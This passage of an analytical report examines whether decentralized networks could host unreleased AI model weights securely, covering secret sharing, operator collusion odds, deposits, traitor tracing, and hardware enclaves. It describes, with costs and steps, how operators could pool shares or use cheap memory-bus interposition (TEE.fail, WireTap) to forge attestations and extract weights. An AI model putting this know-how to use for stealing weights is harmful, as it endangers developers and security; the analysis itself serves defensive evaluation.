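A developer who wanted to protect only the weights could let the operators see the router's choices, and the network could then run only the chosen experts. *CipherGenome* (2026), a homomorphic design for genetic data, lets its servers see which layer and expert each job uses, but it treats the weights as public. With secret-shared weights, the operators still couldn't read the experts, but they would learn something about customers' prompts and about how the router behaves.

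### What engineering can improve and what distance prevents

Better protocols can remove much of the current overhead. Masking the weights only once would eliminate most of Puma's traffic, and function secret sharing has already reduced the waiting. Faster processors will shorten the computation, and Huang and colleagues expect processors to keep improving faster than long-distance networks.

Processing many customers' inputs together also raises throughput. Huang and colleagues found that, on a fast link with a 70-millisecond delay, processing 128 inputs together increased BERT-Base throughput 51-fold for the protocol that converts to binary digits and 25-fold for function secret sharing. No customer gets an answer sooner, but this could suit work that can wait until the next day. The network would also need a steady supply of keys. In one of Huang and colleagues' simulations with a small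 image-recognition model, throughput fell from about six queries per second to 0.4 once the prepared keys ran out.

Speculative decoding may help even more here than in plain sharding. Li and colleagues found that running 8 tokens through a secure model took 1.2 times as long as running one, and 16 took 1.5 times as long. In their system, the customer's computer guesses several tokens with a public model, and the secure model checks them together. This made generation 2.1 to 6 times as fast. At best, it would reduce the 2 minutes 40 seconds per token calculated earlier to about 27 seconds.

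But the method works best when the public model guesses well, so Li and colleagues train it to imitate the private one. The developer of a withheld model would have to either publish a small imitation of it or run that imitation on its own servers. Developers try to stop others from training imitations of their models, so many would probably run it themselves.

The remaining delay comes from distance, so faster processors and more bandwidth can't reduce it. Light travels through optical fiber at about 200,000 kilometers per second, so a message takes at least 20 milliseconds to cross 4,000 kilometers, roughly the width of the United States. If a protocol needed only ten rounds per layer and both operators always sent their messages at the same moment, a 60-layer model would still spend 12 seconds per pass waiting. With the best speedup Li and colleagues measured, that is 2 seconds per token,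 or 17 minutes for a 500-token answer.

Only fewer rounds of communication or shorter distances can reduce the network delay. Some known protocols need just a few rounds regardless of how many layers a model has, but they send far more data. Homomorphic encryption needs only one message in each direction but requires much more computation. Neither approach is close to practical for a model of this size, though no law of physics rules them out.

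Moving the operators closer together would reduce the delay. At 100 kilometers, a message takes half a millisecond, and the same 600 rounds would take 0.3 seconds. A group of well-connected operators in one city might eventually run a secret-shared model at a tolerable speed if the other overheads also fell. But Huang and colleagues consider servers in one place a less realistic setting for this kind of protection, because a single provider may control them all. Requiring operators to be close together also leaves fewer candidates and makes them more likely to share a building, an internet provider or an owner.

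## Whether independent operators would keep from colluding

Secret sharing fails once the number of operators who pool their shares reaches the collusion threshold. The additive shares described earlier fail only if every operator colludes, but many faster protocols have a lower threshold. Zhang and colleagues note that most three- and four-party systems for deep learning tolerate only one corrupt party, so two operators who pool their shares can break the secrecy.

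### A copied share leaves no trace

An operator can send false numbers, or follow every instruction and secretly keep a copy of its share. *Traceable Quantum Secret Sharing* (2026), which concerns quantum data, treats these as separate threats. A forged share can serve as evidence that others can check, but an operator who leaks a genuine share sends the same messages at the same times as everyone else.

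The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR, 2025) published an abstract that draws a similar contrast. Participants in a blockchain can detect and punish active misbehavior, but leaked information is "often impossible to detect". In *Collusion-Deterrent Threshold Information Escrow*, Mangipudi and colleagues (2021) describe the same weakness in services that hold a message until some condition is met, where colluding agents can unlock it early without anyone noticing. Two operators who wanted a model's weights could copy their shares to drives, meet, and add the shares together on a third machine.

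Colluding operators also have plenty of time to steal the weights, and they need to succeed only once. A model may stay valuable for a year or more, whereas a sealed bid loses its value when the auction ends.

### How often a random draw fails

Suppose one thief controls 10% of the nodes in a large network. The network picks three nodes at random to hold shares of a model, and any two of them can together recover it. The thief has a 2.7% chance (3 × 0.1² × 0.9) of controlling exactly two of the three and a 0.1% chance (0.1³) of controlling all three, so the total chance that the thief can recover the model is 2.8%.

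A busy network would need many such committees at once. Each would hold shares of the same weights, so a single bad committee would leak the model. The chance that at least one of N committees is bad is 1 − 0.972^N, which is 51% for 25 committees and 94% for 100. With 1,000 committees, the thief would control about 28 on average.

| Nodes per committee | Colluders needed | Chance that one draw fails | Chance that at least one of 1,000 fails |
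|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2.8% | Almost certain |
| 3 | 3 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 11 | 6 | 0.03% | 26% |
| 21 | 11 | 0.00014% | 0.14% |

Larger committees are much safer, but each member has to store a share of every weight (8 TB for a trillion weights) and exchange messages with the others. Packing two weights into each share would save storage, but a committee of 11 could then withstand only four colluders, and the chance of drawing too many colluders would rise from 0.03% to 0.28%.

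The risk depends on the thief's share of the network. If the thief controls 30% of the nodes instead of 10%, the chance that a 21-node committee fails rises from about one in 740,000 to one in 38. A permissionless network has no way to count the people behind its nodes, so its designers can't know which of these figures applies.

A network could avoid repeated draws by keeping one committee for as long as it hosts the model. It would then face the 2.8% risk only once, but the thief could bribe one member in January and hack another in June. Periodic re-sharing is meant to prevent this. *Proactive Refresh for Accountable Threshold Signatures*, by Boneh, Partap and Rotem, applies it to signing keys. The members change their shares from time to time while the key stays the same.

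In the earlier example, three operators held 17, 88 and 37, which add up to 42 in arithmetic that starts again after 99. To refresh these shares, the operators jointly generate three random numbers that add up to 0, say 20, 35 and 45, and each adds one to their share. The new shares are 37, 23 and 82, which still add up to 42. A thief who copied the 17 in January and gets the 23 and 82 in June ends up with 22 instead of 42. Refreshing works only if the operators delete their old shares while they are still honest, which nobody can verify.

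Replacing the members is riskier than refreshing their shares, because each new committee could be a bad one. In a doctoral thesis, Anders Konring studies protocols that use small random committees whose members each send a single message, which gives a thief little time to find and bribe them. That could suit a short key, but an operator with a 100 Mbps connection would need more than a week to receive 8 TB of shares. Even if the network replaced a two-of-three committee only once a week, the chance of at least one bad committee within a year would be 77%. For model weights, a large fixed committee that refreshes its shares seems better.

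### Seventy-two machines

A plainly sharded network has no committees, so a thief needs just one node in each stage. Suppose the model has 20 stages and the network assigns nodes to them at random. The thief's first node always gets a stage they don't have yet. Once they have 19 stages, each further node has only a one in 20 chance of getting the last one, which takes 20 nodes on average. The average for the whole set is:

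20/20 + 20/19 + 20/18 + … + 20/1 ≈ 72 nodes

About 120 nodes would give the thief a 95% chance of holding every stage at once.

If the model has a trillion weights, each stage takes up 100 GB and fits on two large data-center graphics processors. If each processor rents for an assumed $3 an hour, 72 nodes cost $432 an hour, or about $10,400 a day. GPT-4's reported training cost of $78 million is about 7,500 times as much, and Long and colleagues put the cost of training large models in the hundreds of millions. Even if processors cost ten times the assumed price, renting the nodes for a day would cost far less than training the model. The thief would also earn the usual fees for processing customers' requests.

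Adding honest copies of each stage doesn't make it harder for a thief to collect all 20 stages, because each of the thief's nodes is still equally likely to get any of them. A waiting list does help. If 10,000 machines compete for 200 places (ten copies of each stage), the thief needs about 3,600 of those machines to get 72 places at once. But with 100 copies of each stage, there are 2,000 places and the thief needs only about 360 machines, so extra honest copies can make the attack easier.

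The changing pieces that Pluralis uses don't stop this thief, who holds every stage at once. Long and colleagues rule out such an attacker by assuming that the network needs far more computing power than any participant can supply. That is plausible for training a very large model, but 200 machines may be enough to run one, and at the assumed price anyone could rent that many for $1,200 an hour.

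A network could combine the two methods by giving each stage its own three-node committee. A thief with 10% of the nodes would then have almost no chance of breaking all 20 stages at once. But the weights recovered from a stage would stay valid after the network redrew the committees, so the thief could collect the stages over time. They would have a 30% chance of holding the whole model after 100 redraws of every committee, and a 93% chance after 200.

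### What a deposit would have to be

Blockchains often require participants to put down a deposit, which they lose if they cheat. A deposit can deter an operator from sending false numbers because the other operators can prove the numbers are false. It can deter secret copying only if the copying can be detected.

Gong, Kate and colleagues (2025), in *Disincentivize Collusion in Verifiable Secret Sharing*, try to make the colluders report each other. The first operator to prove knowledge of the secret gets a reward, and all the others lose their deposits. Suppose two operators collude and both rush to report. The slower one wins the race at most half the time. An honest operator simply earns the service fee, while this colluder gains the value of the secret and then has an even chance of keeping the fee and getting the reward or of losing the deposit. Honesty pays better if:

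½ × (deposit + fee − reward) > value of the secret to one colluder

Suppose a buyer offers $100 million for the weights and two members of a three-operator committee split it, gaining $50 million each. If the fee and reward are small, each operator has to deposit more than $100 million, or more than $300 million for the whole committee. With 21 operators and a threshold of 11, each colluder's share is only about $9 million, so a deposit of a little over $18 million each is enough, but the 21 deposits total about $380 million. If each colluder could sell a separate copy for the full price, every deposit would have to exceed $200 million.

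Ethereum, by comparison, has long let people become validators for a deposit of 32 ether, or $160,000 at $5,000 per ether. Long and colleagues' design requires newcomers to prove they have the hardware to run at least one stage. Most people who lend a network their Mac or gaming card could not deposit $160,000, let alone $18 million.

These calculations also assume that colluders will report each other. If they don't, and the network has only a one in ten chance of catching them some other way, deterring a $50 million gain requires a deposit of $500 million. No deposit is large enough if the network has no chance of catching them.

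Colluders may have good reasons to stay silent. One person who owns both nodes has no partner who might report first. Separate owners can bind each other through what Kelkar, Ganesh and colleagues (2025) call "smart collusion" in *Breaking Omertà*. The colluders set up an agreement, much like a blockchain contract, that automatically fines anyone who reports the others. Kelkar and colleagues prove that no whistleblowing scheme is unconditionally secure against such colluders, even if reports are anonymous and identify everyone involved. The paper's own scheme needs only a small deposit. It can resist smart colluders even if they back their secret agreement with deposits that are larger by a factor of roughly the collusion threshold, or about 11 times as large for a threshold of 11.

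Gong and colleagues also assume that no outsider offers the operators an unlimited amount of money. That may be reasonable for a small cryptocurrency wallet, but a state-backed thief with a budget of up to $1 billion could offer bribes that also cover the operators' lost deposits.

Innocent operators can also lose their deposits. In an ordinary threshold scheme, enough colluders can calculate everyone else's shares, so knowing the secret doesn't prove who took part. With 21 operators and a threshold of 11, Gong and colleagues' first mechanism deters collusion if at most nine operators are malicious, meaning willing to do harm even at their own expense. If ten are malicious, ten innocent operators can lose their deposits. With a two-of-three committee, the mechanism can't tolerate even one malicious operator.

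The second mechanism avoids this by limiting which groups can recover the secret. In one example, seven operators form seven groups of three, and any two operators share exactly one group, so if two colluders report, the third must be the remaining member of that group. Innocent operators keep their deposits even if two others are malicious, but at this size a single malicious operator can defeat the deterrent. Three absent operators can also make recovery impossible, whereas an ordinary scheme in which any three of seven can recover the secret fails only when five are absent.

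### What it takes to name a traitor

Cryptographers have also tried to make leaked shares traceable. In *Traceable Secret Sharing and Applications* (2021), Goyal, Song and Srinivasan imagine a small cloud company, run by Bob, that holds a share of a customer's secret and badly needs money. A collector offers $100 for the share and supplies a program that removes anything that could identify the seller. Bob's contract makes him liable for leaks, but the customer can't prove that the altered share came from him, because she could have computed it herself.

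The scheme builds each share from two parts. One contains something only Bob knows, so the customer can't frame him. The other hides something only the customer knows, so she can recognize his share after a leak. To prove her case in court, she needs the collector's programs, the altered shares the sellers handed over, and the program that combines them. She might get these from an undercover agent, a police seizure or a collector willing to sell them.

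The scheme can trace sellers even if the collector gets enough shares to recover the secret. But Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that tracing becomes "meaningless" once enough servers pool their shares and recover the secret without a collector, and they leave colluders who use secure multi-party computation to future work. They also extend the scheme to servers that compute on a customer's secret data, which is closer to running a hidden model. However, the guaranteed chance of identifying a seller is then roughly inversely proportional to the size of the computation. A model with a trillion weights needs about a trillion multiplications per token, so the guaranteed chance would be on the order of one in a trillion, though the actual chance might be higher.

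Storage could be another obstacle. Hoffmann notes in *Traceable Secret Sharing Based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem* that the shares in the 2021 scheme grow with the square of the secret's size. If an operator applied the scheme separately to each 64-bit number, 8 TB of shares could grow to about 512 TB.

*Accountability for Misbehavior in Threshold Decryption via Threshold Traitor Tracing* (Boneh, Partap and Rotem, 2024) presents a way to trace a group that reaches the threshold, but only when the secret is a decryption key. The group builds a program that decrypts messages and sells it to an outsider. A whistleblower passes the program to an investigator, who feeds it specially prepared messages and can identify at least one of the sellers from its answers, without needing to read the code. Hoffmann credits Boneh and colleagues with the first practical constructions of traceable secret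 sharing, which applies to groups that fall short of the threshold.

Tracing works because the decryption program being sold has to contain something derived from the sellers' keys. A stolen model has no such link to the sellers, because any group of operators with enough shares recovers the same weights, and the file runs without their keys. If the network encrypted the weights and split only the decryption key among operators, colluders could decrypt the file once and sell the plain copy. Boneh and colleagues acknowledge that sellers can escape tracing by keeping the program and decrypting messages for the buyer anonymously. They expect some buyers to refuse this arrangement, because the sellers would see each message first and could exploit it themselves. A buyer of model weights might not mind if the sellers kept a copy.

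The developer could give each committee a slightly different version of the model, so that it could trace a leaked copy to a committee, though not to the members responsible. A thief could try to remove the differences by retraining the model.

Later work has exposed weaknesses in these tracing methods and fixed some of them. *Traceable Secret Sharing Revisited* (Goyal, Jain and Partap, 2025) shows that colluders too few to recover the secret can easily build programs that defeat all earlier guarantees for traceable secret sharing, and proposes stronger schemes. *Catching Many Traitors in Threshold Traitor Tracing* (Boneh, Partap and Zhandry, 2026) points out that many schemes identify only one member of a colluding group, and proves that identifying nearly all of them with existing techniques requires much longer encrypted messages. According to *Public Traceability in Threshold Decryption*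 (Canard, Papon and Phan, 2025), some of the 2024 schemes also rely on a central authority with a secret tracing key. A decentralized network using those schemes would have to agree on who holds the key.

Other designs produce evidence when key holders collude to recover a secret. Key holders can use multi-party computation to decrypt messages without anyone noticing, so *Detecting Rogue Decryption in (Threshold) Encryption via Self-Incriminating Proofs* (Chiang, David and colleagues, 2024) proposes encryption that produces proof against them when they do. Dziembowski, Faust and colleagues (2024) let one colluder prove to an outside judge that the group illegally recovered a secret, even if the colluders used multi-party computation to hide their shares from each other. This scheme assumes that no large group of colluders trust one another, which fails if one person runs enough nodes under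 different names to reach the threshold.

The papers on these schemes mostly cover blockchain transactions, cryptocurrency wallets, votes and auctions, and none reports testing a scheme on the weights of a language model. Tracing could make it riskier for an operator to sell a share to a stranger. It protects much less against a group that can recover the weights privately without handing over any evidence.

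### Committees with names and addresses

Supporters of secret sharing can reply that the operators don't have to be anonymous. A developer could choose five institutions in different countries, such as universities, cloud companies and national research centers, and let any three of them together recover the weights. The developer would know who they were, so one person couldn't pose as all five. It could also inspect their premises and sue them for breach of contract.

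If each of the five institutions has a 1% chance of leaking its share in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that at least three do so is about one in 100,000. That is much safer than trusting any one of them with the whole model. But if there is also a one in 1,000 chance each year of something that affects all five, such as a flaw in software they share, that is about 100 times as likely as three separate leaks. The developer would therefore want the institutions to use different software, hardware suppliers and administrators, as well as to be in different countries.

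Legal liability doesn't make a leak easier to prove. Bob's company had a name, an address and a contract that could bankrupt him, but he could still safely sell his share if nobody could trace the sale to him. Named institutions have more to lose than anonymous operators, and they keep staff records and access logs that investigators can examine. But their employees can still take bribes, and a government could order an institution in its own country to hand over its share. The government would then need two more shares, which would be harder to get if the other institutions were in countries that don't cooperate with it. The distance between countries would also slow every exchange of messages between the institutions.

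The arrangement would still spread control, since no single company or government could take the weights. But the developer would choose the members and nobody else could join, so it would be closer to a laboratory dividing its model among five trusted data centers than to a network open to anyone. Government orders to three of the institutions could shut the model down, so it wouldn't offer the protection from censorship that many supporters of open networks want. Independent operators could forward requests and handle payments but couldn't hold any shares.

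## Hardware enclaves on machines the operator owns

An enclave would make a committee unnecessary, because one operator could run the whole model on one machine at close to normal speed while the chip prevented the operator from accessing the weights. In *Privacy-Preserving Decentralized AI with Confidential Computing*, Lee, António and Khan (2024) proposed this for Atoma, a permissionless network on which owners of proprietary models could earn money by running them on strangers' hardware. They acknowledged that enclaves were at an early stage and might have hardware flaws, but thought them the best option until cryptographic methods matured. Manifold has since built Targon on much the same idea.

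### Running weights that the owner can't read

In a confidential virtual machine, the processor encrypts everything the virtual machine writes to the memory chips and decrypts it when reading it back. The key stays inside the processor. The hardware's owner can start and stop the virtual machine but sees only scrambled data when reading its memory.

Large models run mostly on graphics processors, which have their own memory. Nvidia's recent data-center processors have a confidential mode that protects this memory. A program in the virtual machine decrypts the weights, re-encrypts them with a key it shares with the graphics processor, and sends them across. Pattern Labs and Anthropic explain that the weights are then unencrypted inside the graphics processor's private memory. The chip protects them there through isolation, by blocking outside access and switching off debugging tools and performance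 counters.

The developer also needs to send the decryption key only to a genuine enclave. As the virtual machine starts, the processor calculates a measurement, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software. Using a secret key that Intel has certified, the processor then signs a statement containing the fingerprint and a public key that the enclave has just created. A key service checks the signature and the fingerprint, then encrypts the decryption key with the public key so that only this enclave can decrypt it.

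All of this depends on the chip's signing key staying secret. Someone with that key could claim that any machine was running any software, and the key service couldn't detect a false claim. Pattern Labs and Anthropic listed this risk in June 2025, four months before researchers extracted such keys from up-to-date servers.

### One boot on Targon

Targon requires a recent Intel server processor and Nvidia's H100, H200 or B200 graphics processors. Patidar and colleagues describe what happens when an operator adds such a machine:

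1. Targon copies a standard Ubuntu system with Nvidia's drivers and encrypts the copy with a random key made for this virtual machine alone.
2. It calculates the measurement that an unaltered start should produce, and stores this with the disk key in its key service.
3. The operator downloads the encrypted disk and starts the virtual machine. At this stage, only a small start-up program can run.
4. The start-up program collects the processor's signed measurements of the firmware and the core of the operating system. It sends them to the key service, which asks Intel to verify the signature.
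5. If the signature is valid and the measurements match, the key service releases the disk key and the virtual machine finishes starting. Otherwise the disk stays locked.
6. About every 72 minutes, a validator sends a new random number, and the virtual machine has to return a fresh signed statement that contains it. The statement includes a report from the graphics processors that they are genuine and in confidential mode. A node that fails gets no more work.

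The random number stops an operator from replaying an old statement. The validators have no access to Intel's verification service, so they can't check the answers themselves and instead pass them to Targon's key service.

Targon sends customers' work only to machines it has already admitted, so a developer could encrypt its weights separately and release them through its own key service. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if anyone other than the model's owner controls the key service, the owner can no longer be sure that the host can't decrypt the weights. They also suggest logging every decryption and, for especially risky models, keeping the service offline except when a machine needs to load the weights. A developer that ran its own key service would depend less on Manifold, but the service would still rely on the same signed statements from the operator's chip.

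Targon also ties each virtual machine to the operator's internet address. If the address changes, the virtual machine becomes permanently inaccessible and the operator has to request a new one. Patidar and colleagues rely on this to keep an operator from moving the disk to other hardware. But an internet address identifies a connection, which all the computers behind one router can share, so it is weak evidence of which machine is running. It also doesn't show who can open the machine's case.

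The regular checks help against an operator who changes the software, but they help less against theft, because a drive that writes 5 GB per second can store a 2 TB model in under seven minutes. An operator who found a way to read the weights without changing the software would still pass the next check.

### An attacker the chips weren't built to stop

Patidar and colleagues assume that the operator physically controls the machine. They list defenses against five attacks: reading or changing the disk, running the virtual machine on other hardware, tampering with its startup, inspecting the graphics processor's memory, and replaying old statements. They don't list attaching a device to the connection between the processor and its memory chips. Targon relies on Intel's memory encryption to defend against that attack.

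Intel doesn't claim that its encryption can withstand such a device. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), a security notice about an attack of this kind, repeats that these physical attacks are out of scope. It lists the fourth and fifth generations of Xeon Scalable and the Xeon 6 as affected. Targon's paper, published five months later, names the fifth generation and a Xeon 6 line as suitable hardware. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that AMD plans no fix for its competing technology because it also considers physical attacks out of scope.

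The exclusion makes sense for the customers these chips were designed for. A company that rents a server from a large cloud provider worries about hackers, other tenants and software the provider controls, but it can usually rely on guards to prevent physical tampering. Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025) note in *Proof of Cloud* that memory encryption does protect against some physical attacks, such as removing the memory chips and reading them elsewhere, but Intel and AMD exclude active tampering with a running machine.

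Intel gave up some protection to make enclaves big enough for servers. Its earlier enclaves on personal computers had stronger memory encryption but could hold at most 512 MB. The server version supports up to 1 TB, which a large model needs, but its encryption is deterministic, so the same data in the same memory location always produces the same encrypted result. An observer who can't decrypt the data may still notice when a value reappears in that location, and can sometimes work out secrets from these repetitions.

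### What $1,000 of equipment can do

In September 2025, researchers disclosed WireTap, an attack on an older generation of Intel servers. The equipment cost about $1,000 (The Hacker News, 2025). A related attack, Battering RAM, needed less than $50 of equipment. SecurityWeek reports that the WireTap team extracted a machine's signing key within 45 minutes. The blockchain networks Phala, Secret, Crust and IntegriTEE relied on the affected enclaves (The Hacker News, 2025). On Phala and Secret, the team used forged statements to obtain keys that could decrypt private contract data across the whole network.

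The experiment on Secret is the closest parallel to a network that hosts secret weights. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, recounts how the researchers joined Secret's test network with a forged statement and received the secret that all its nodes share. (A TEE, or trusted execution environment, is an enclave.) One dishonest node was therefore enough, as it would be on a network where every node held the same model. The WireTap researchers recommended that networks stop letting just anyone join as a trusted node.

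A month later, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue extended the attack to newer servers, including those with Intel's confidential virtual machines. In *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto et al., IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, 2026), they put the cost of the equipment at under $1,000, excluding the server, compared with about $170,000 in earlier work. They consider the attack feasible for hobbyists with secondhand equipment.

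The attack requires physical access to the server and, as Schneier (2025) points out in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, control of its operating system. An outsider would struggle to get either in a cloud data center, but the owner of a machine on an open network has both from the start. An operator would have months to carry out the attack, which takes three minutes according to Schneier and about 15 minutes according to the Ritual essay.

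Chuang and colleagues report several consequences:

- They extracted signing keys from fully updated Intel machines that had the highest trust status. With such a key, they could sign statements about enclaves that didn't exist.
- They presented another computer's Nvidia report as their own, and so ran work on graphics processors without any protection while appearing to be in confidential mode.
- They took a secret directly out of an enclave belonging to the Secret network. Better protection for the signing keys alone would therefore not be enough.
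- They extracted signing keys from a virtual machine on AMD's newest server processors, despite a feature meant to hide the scrambled data from the host.

TEE.fail did not attack Targon, and nobody has publicly shown the theft of a frontier model this way. But Targon's key service checks a signed statement before releasing a key, and TEE.fail makes it possible to forge one. Targon places the Nvidia report inside Intel's statement to bind the two, but that binding also relies on the Intel key. A developer that accepted such statements from machines whose operators it didn't know could end up sending its weights to an ordinary, unprotected server.

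A curious operator with ordinary skills might still fail, since specialists did this work and some of it was difficult. An enclave also prevents the casual snooping that would be easy if the model were readable on a home computer. But with hundreds of operators, only one has to succeed or hire someone who can. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group quoted by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, defines the goal as making theft by a machine's owner not "economically or logically viable". Needing $1,000 of equipment does little to deter the theft of a model that cost $78 million to train.

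Intel told the researchers that it can't fix the memory encryption on current processors with an update. Chuang and colleagues expect such attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

### Checking where the machine is

After TEE.fail, the affected projects cited the physical security of their servers. Phala (2025) acknowledged that attestation "proves what is running, but not where it runs or who can touch it". It considered its own service safe because its servers are in professional data centers with biometric locks, video surveillance and audits. Secret Network made a similar argument about its commercial AI products, which run on servers it operates itself in certified facilities.

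Phala, Secret, Near, Oasis, Nillion and others then launched Proof of Cloud, a consortium whose members check the origin of each other's servers and vouch that the servers are in data centers that prevent physical access. Phala wants anyone to be able to confirm that work runs only on approved processors in known places. New operators can join, but must show where their hardware is.

Flashbots, which develops the BuilderNet system for the Ethereum blockchain, already required operators to use approved clouds. After Chuang and colleagues broke into a test copy of BuilderNet in a laboratory, Flashbots replied that the attack wouldn't work on the real system, because a node also needs an approved internet address and must run in a vetted data center. Flashbots hopes to open BuilderNet to any machine that can prove it is in an approved facility, which would still exclude servers in people's homes.

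Targon's operators might lose less from such a rule than Darkbloom's. Targon accepts only server-grade processors, and a server with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts, so many of these machines are probably in commercial data centers already. But many data centers rent space to customers who bring their own servers and may open them whenever they like. A proof of location would protect the weights only if the data center also kept owners away from their machines.

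Intel has proposed a way for hosting companies to vouch for their machines, called Platform Ownership Endorsement, which Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach describe in *Mind the Gap*. When a data center installs a server, the machine generates an identity number, and the company signs a token certifying that the number belongs to a machine in its inventory. Every statement the machine's enclave later produces includes this number, and a customer accepts the machine if the number matches the one in the token. Resetting the machine creates a new number and makes the old token useless, so a company can replace the identity of a server that may have been compromised.

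According to the Ritual essay, any hosting company could issue these endorsements, not only the largest clouds. A network could then use many independent data centers. But the system is optional, and Intel hadn't released the tools for it when the essay appeared. The system also leaves out the hypervisor, the host software that manages the virtual machines.

Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA), which Flashbots developed with academic researchers, covers the hypervisor too. Many servers contain a security chip called a TPM, which records the software the machine started. DCEA relies on the data center to certify this chip and on Intel to certify the processor. It then checks that the records from the chip and the processor describe the same virtual machine on the same server. This keeps an operator from combining a genuine report from a cloud server with an enclave on a machine at home.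 Rezabek and colleagues built a working version on Intel servers in Google's cloud. AMD's technology doesn't yet record enough about running software to support DCEA.

DCEA treats the data center as a neutral party. Rezabek and colleagues assume that a provider would lose far more in reputation and future revenue by tampering with a server than it could gain. This is reasonable for Google or Amazon, whose cloud businesses are worth far more than any single model. It is less convincing for a small hosting company in financial trouble if a buyer offers $100 million for the weights. Even at a large company, a technician who takes a bribe doesn't bear most of the damage to its reputation.

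Both systems share a gap, which Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach describe. The proof shows where a server was at one moment, and it relies on the provider's inventory. A dishonest data center could remove an endorsed server from the building while its identity number stayed valid. The server could then keep proving that it was in a data center until its token expired or someone updated the inventory. If tokens lasted 90 days, a server removed just after getting one could pass these checks for almost three months. Phala promises to detect and exclude relocated hardware "immediately", but it can only do so if somebody notices the move.

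Moving a server usually means switching it off, so a network could withhold the weights after every outage until someone had inspected the machine again. This would catch some moves, but it wouldn't help against someone who works in the data center and can attach the device there.

### Weights that laboratories already place elsewhere

Laboratories do trust other companies' hardware. Anthropic sells Claude through Amazon's and Google's clouds, and OpenAI sells its models through Microsoft's. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also suggest using enclaves at smaller providers close to users, which would shorten delays. Since 2025, Google has offered Gemini on customers' premises through Google Distributed Cloud, including at sites without an internet connection. Nvidia's confidential computing is meant to protect both the model and the customer's data there.

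On-premises hosting comes closest to what a decentralized network would need, because the customer controls the building. It also shows that at least one laboratory, Google, accepts the risk of placing weights it has not released outside its own data centers. But Google chooses these customers, knows who they are and can take them to court.

| Where the model runs | Who can open the machine | What deters them besides the chip |
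|---|---|---|
| Large cloud provider | Some of the provider's staff | Guards, access records, contract, reputation |
| Customer's premises | The customer's staff | Contract, the customer's own security |
| Network limited to endorsed data centers | Data-center staff, and perhaps the machine's owner | Guards, the data center's reputation |
| Open network | The operator | Loss of future payments |

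A guarded building adds substantially to an enclave's security. According to the Ritual essay, Google's data centers have armed guards, biometric locks, constant surveillance and six layers of physical access control. To repeat the TEE.fail attack there, someone would have to bring in equipment, attach it to a live server and retrieve the data. Several people would probably know, and cameras and access records might identify them. An operator attacking a machine on their own premises would face no such records or witnesses.

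The Ritual essay compares enclaves from three large clouds and concludes that customers have to trust the operator of each one too. At the time of writing, Google's Intel-based virtual machines carried no signature to show that they were running in a Google building, so someone could start the same firmware in a basement and get an identical-looking statement. Microsoft does certify that a machine is in its cloud, but customers can't independently confirm what Microsoft's software layer does. Amazon's Nitro lacks the kind of memory encryption Intel and AMD provide, so it depends openly on trust in Amazon.

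Dionna Glaze, who worked on this technology at Google before moving to Apple, is skeptical of trying to eliminate the need to trust the host. The Ritual essay quotes her as calling that aim "a bad one", since no layer of security is perfect. In her view, confidential computing makes it too difficult for anyone to compel a cloud company to hand over customers' data, and a company that stole from its customers would destroy its own business. The threat of losing its business deters a company with billions of dollars in future sales, but an anonymous operator has no comparable business to lose.

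Contracts and guards offer less protection from governments. A national security letter, which US authorities use to demand records, can forbid a cloud company to tell its customer about the demand. The Ritual essay reports more than 11,000 such letters in 2023. It also suggests that Intel and AMD probably keep keys that authorities could demand, but calls this speculative. A power to obtain records may not extend to signing keys. The essay recommends splitting confidential data among operators in different countries with secure multi-party computation. Each operator could hold its shares in an enclave, so a thief would have to break several enclaves in different places. With current protocols, a large model split over those distances would take minutes to generate each token.

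Operator-owned machines fall far short of the security RAND recommends for the most dangerous models. For its two highest security levels, RAND recommends enclaves that protect against physical attacks and that create and store their own encryption keys. Intel and AMD don't promise protection against physical attacks for their current technologies. Walls and guards can partly make up for this in a data center, but not when the operator is the suspected thief.

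### Hardware that could withstand its owner

Better chips could change this. Chuang and colleagues consider deterministic encryption a basic problem and call for research into memory encryption that avoids it without shrinking the enclave. A chip with such encryption would hide repeated values, although its owner could still look for other weaknesses. Graphics processors would need similar protection, as would the connections between them when a model is too large for one.

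Flashbots names several efforts to build hardware that resists physical attack. Its own Trustless TEE initiative aims to develop chips that stay secure even if someone tampers with the supply chain or the finished machine. FlexHEG is working on physically secure hardware for AI in the cloud, and spaceTEE proposes to put computers on satellites, where operators can't easily reach them. OpenTitan and Tropic Square develop open designs for small security chips, which can protect keys but don't run large models. Flashbots presents this work as research and development, not as equipment that a network could order today.

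Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach suggest deriving each chip's secret from tiny random differences in its manufacture, so the maker wouldn't have to install the secret or keep a copy. They also want outsiders to be able to verify the hardware and software. Apple instead controls the hardware for its Private Cloud Compute servers from manufacture to operation. This leaves fewer companies to trust, but nobody outside Apple can independently verify the hardware, and an open network couldn't adopt this approach without giving one company control of every machine.

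Software attacks are a concern as well as physical ones. The security blog Unmitigated Risk has compiled a timeline of enclave attacks that includes several software attacks on AMD and Intel confidential virtual machines in 2023 and 2024. In a 2024 attack called HyperTheft, researchers extracted a model's weights by observing patterns in encrypted memory. It is unclear how well this would work on a language model held mostly in a graphics processor's memory, but the attack shows that weights can be reached without forging a signed statement.

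Chip makers can often fix software attacks with an update, but the update comes too late for a model if an operator has already copied its weights. A bank that processes new transactions every day benefits more, because the update protects all later transactions. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also warn that thieves may save encrypted weights, hoping to decrypt them later. A thief would normally have to steal the encrypted file first, but an open network sends it to every operator.

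Even if new chips fixed the weakness behind TEE.fail, existing processors would still have it for as long as they are in use. A network that required stronger hardware would therefore have to reject the servers its operators already own, and they would have to buy new equipment instead of lending idle machines.

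## Whether the economics would attract operators and model owners

Lending an idle computer costs its owner little more than electricity, but an operator who has to buy a server needs to earn back its price. A network that hosted secret weights would probably need operators who buy servers. It would also need model developers who expected to gain more from using it than they risked.

### What operators earn now

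Petals relied on volunteers and gave them no financial reason to stay, which is why Delphi Digital calls its importance "conceptual, not commercial". Figures for how many operators its public network has had are hard to find. People may volunteer to run a public model because they want to use it or keep it available, but they have less reason to donate electricity to a company that sells access to a proprietary one.

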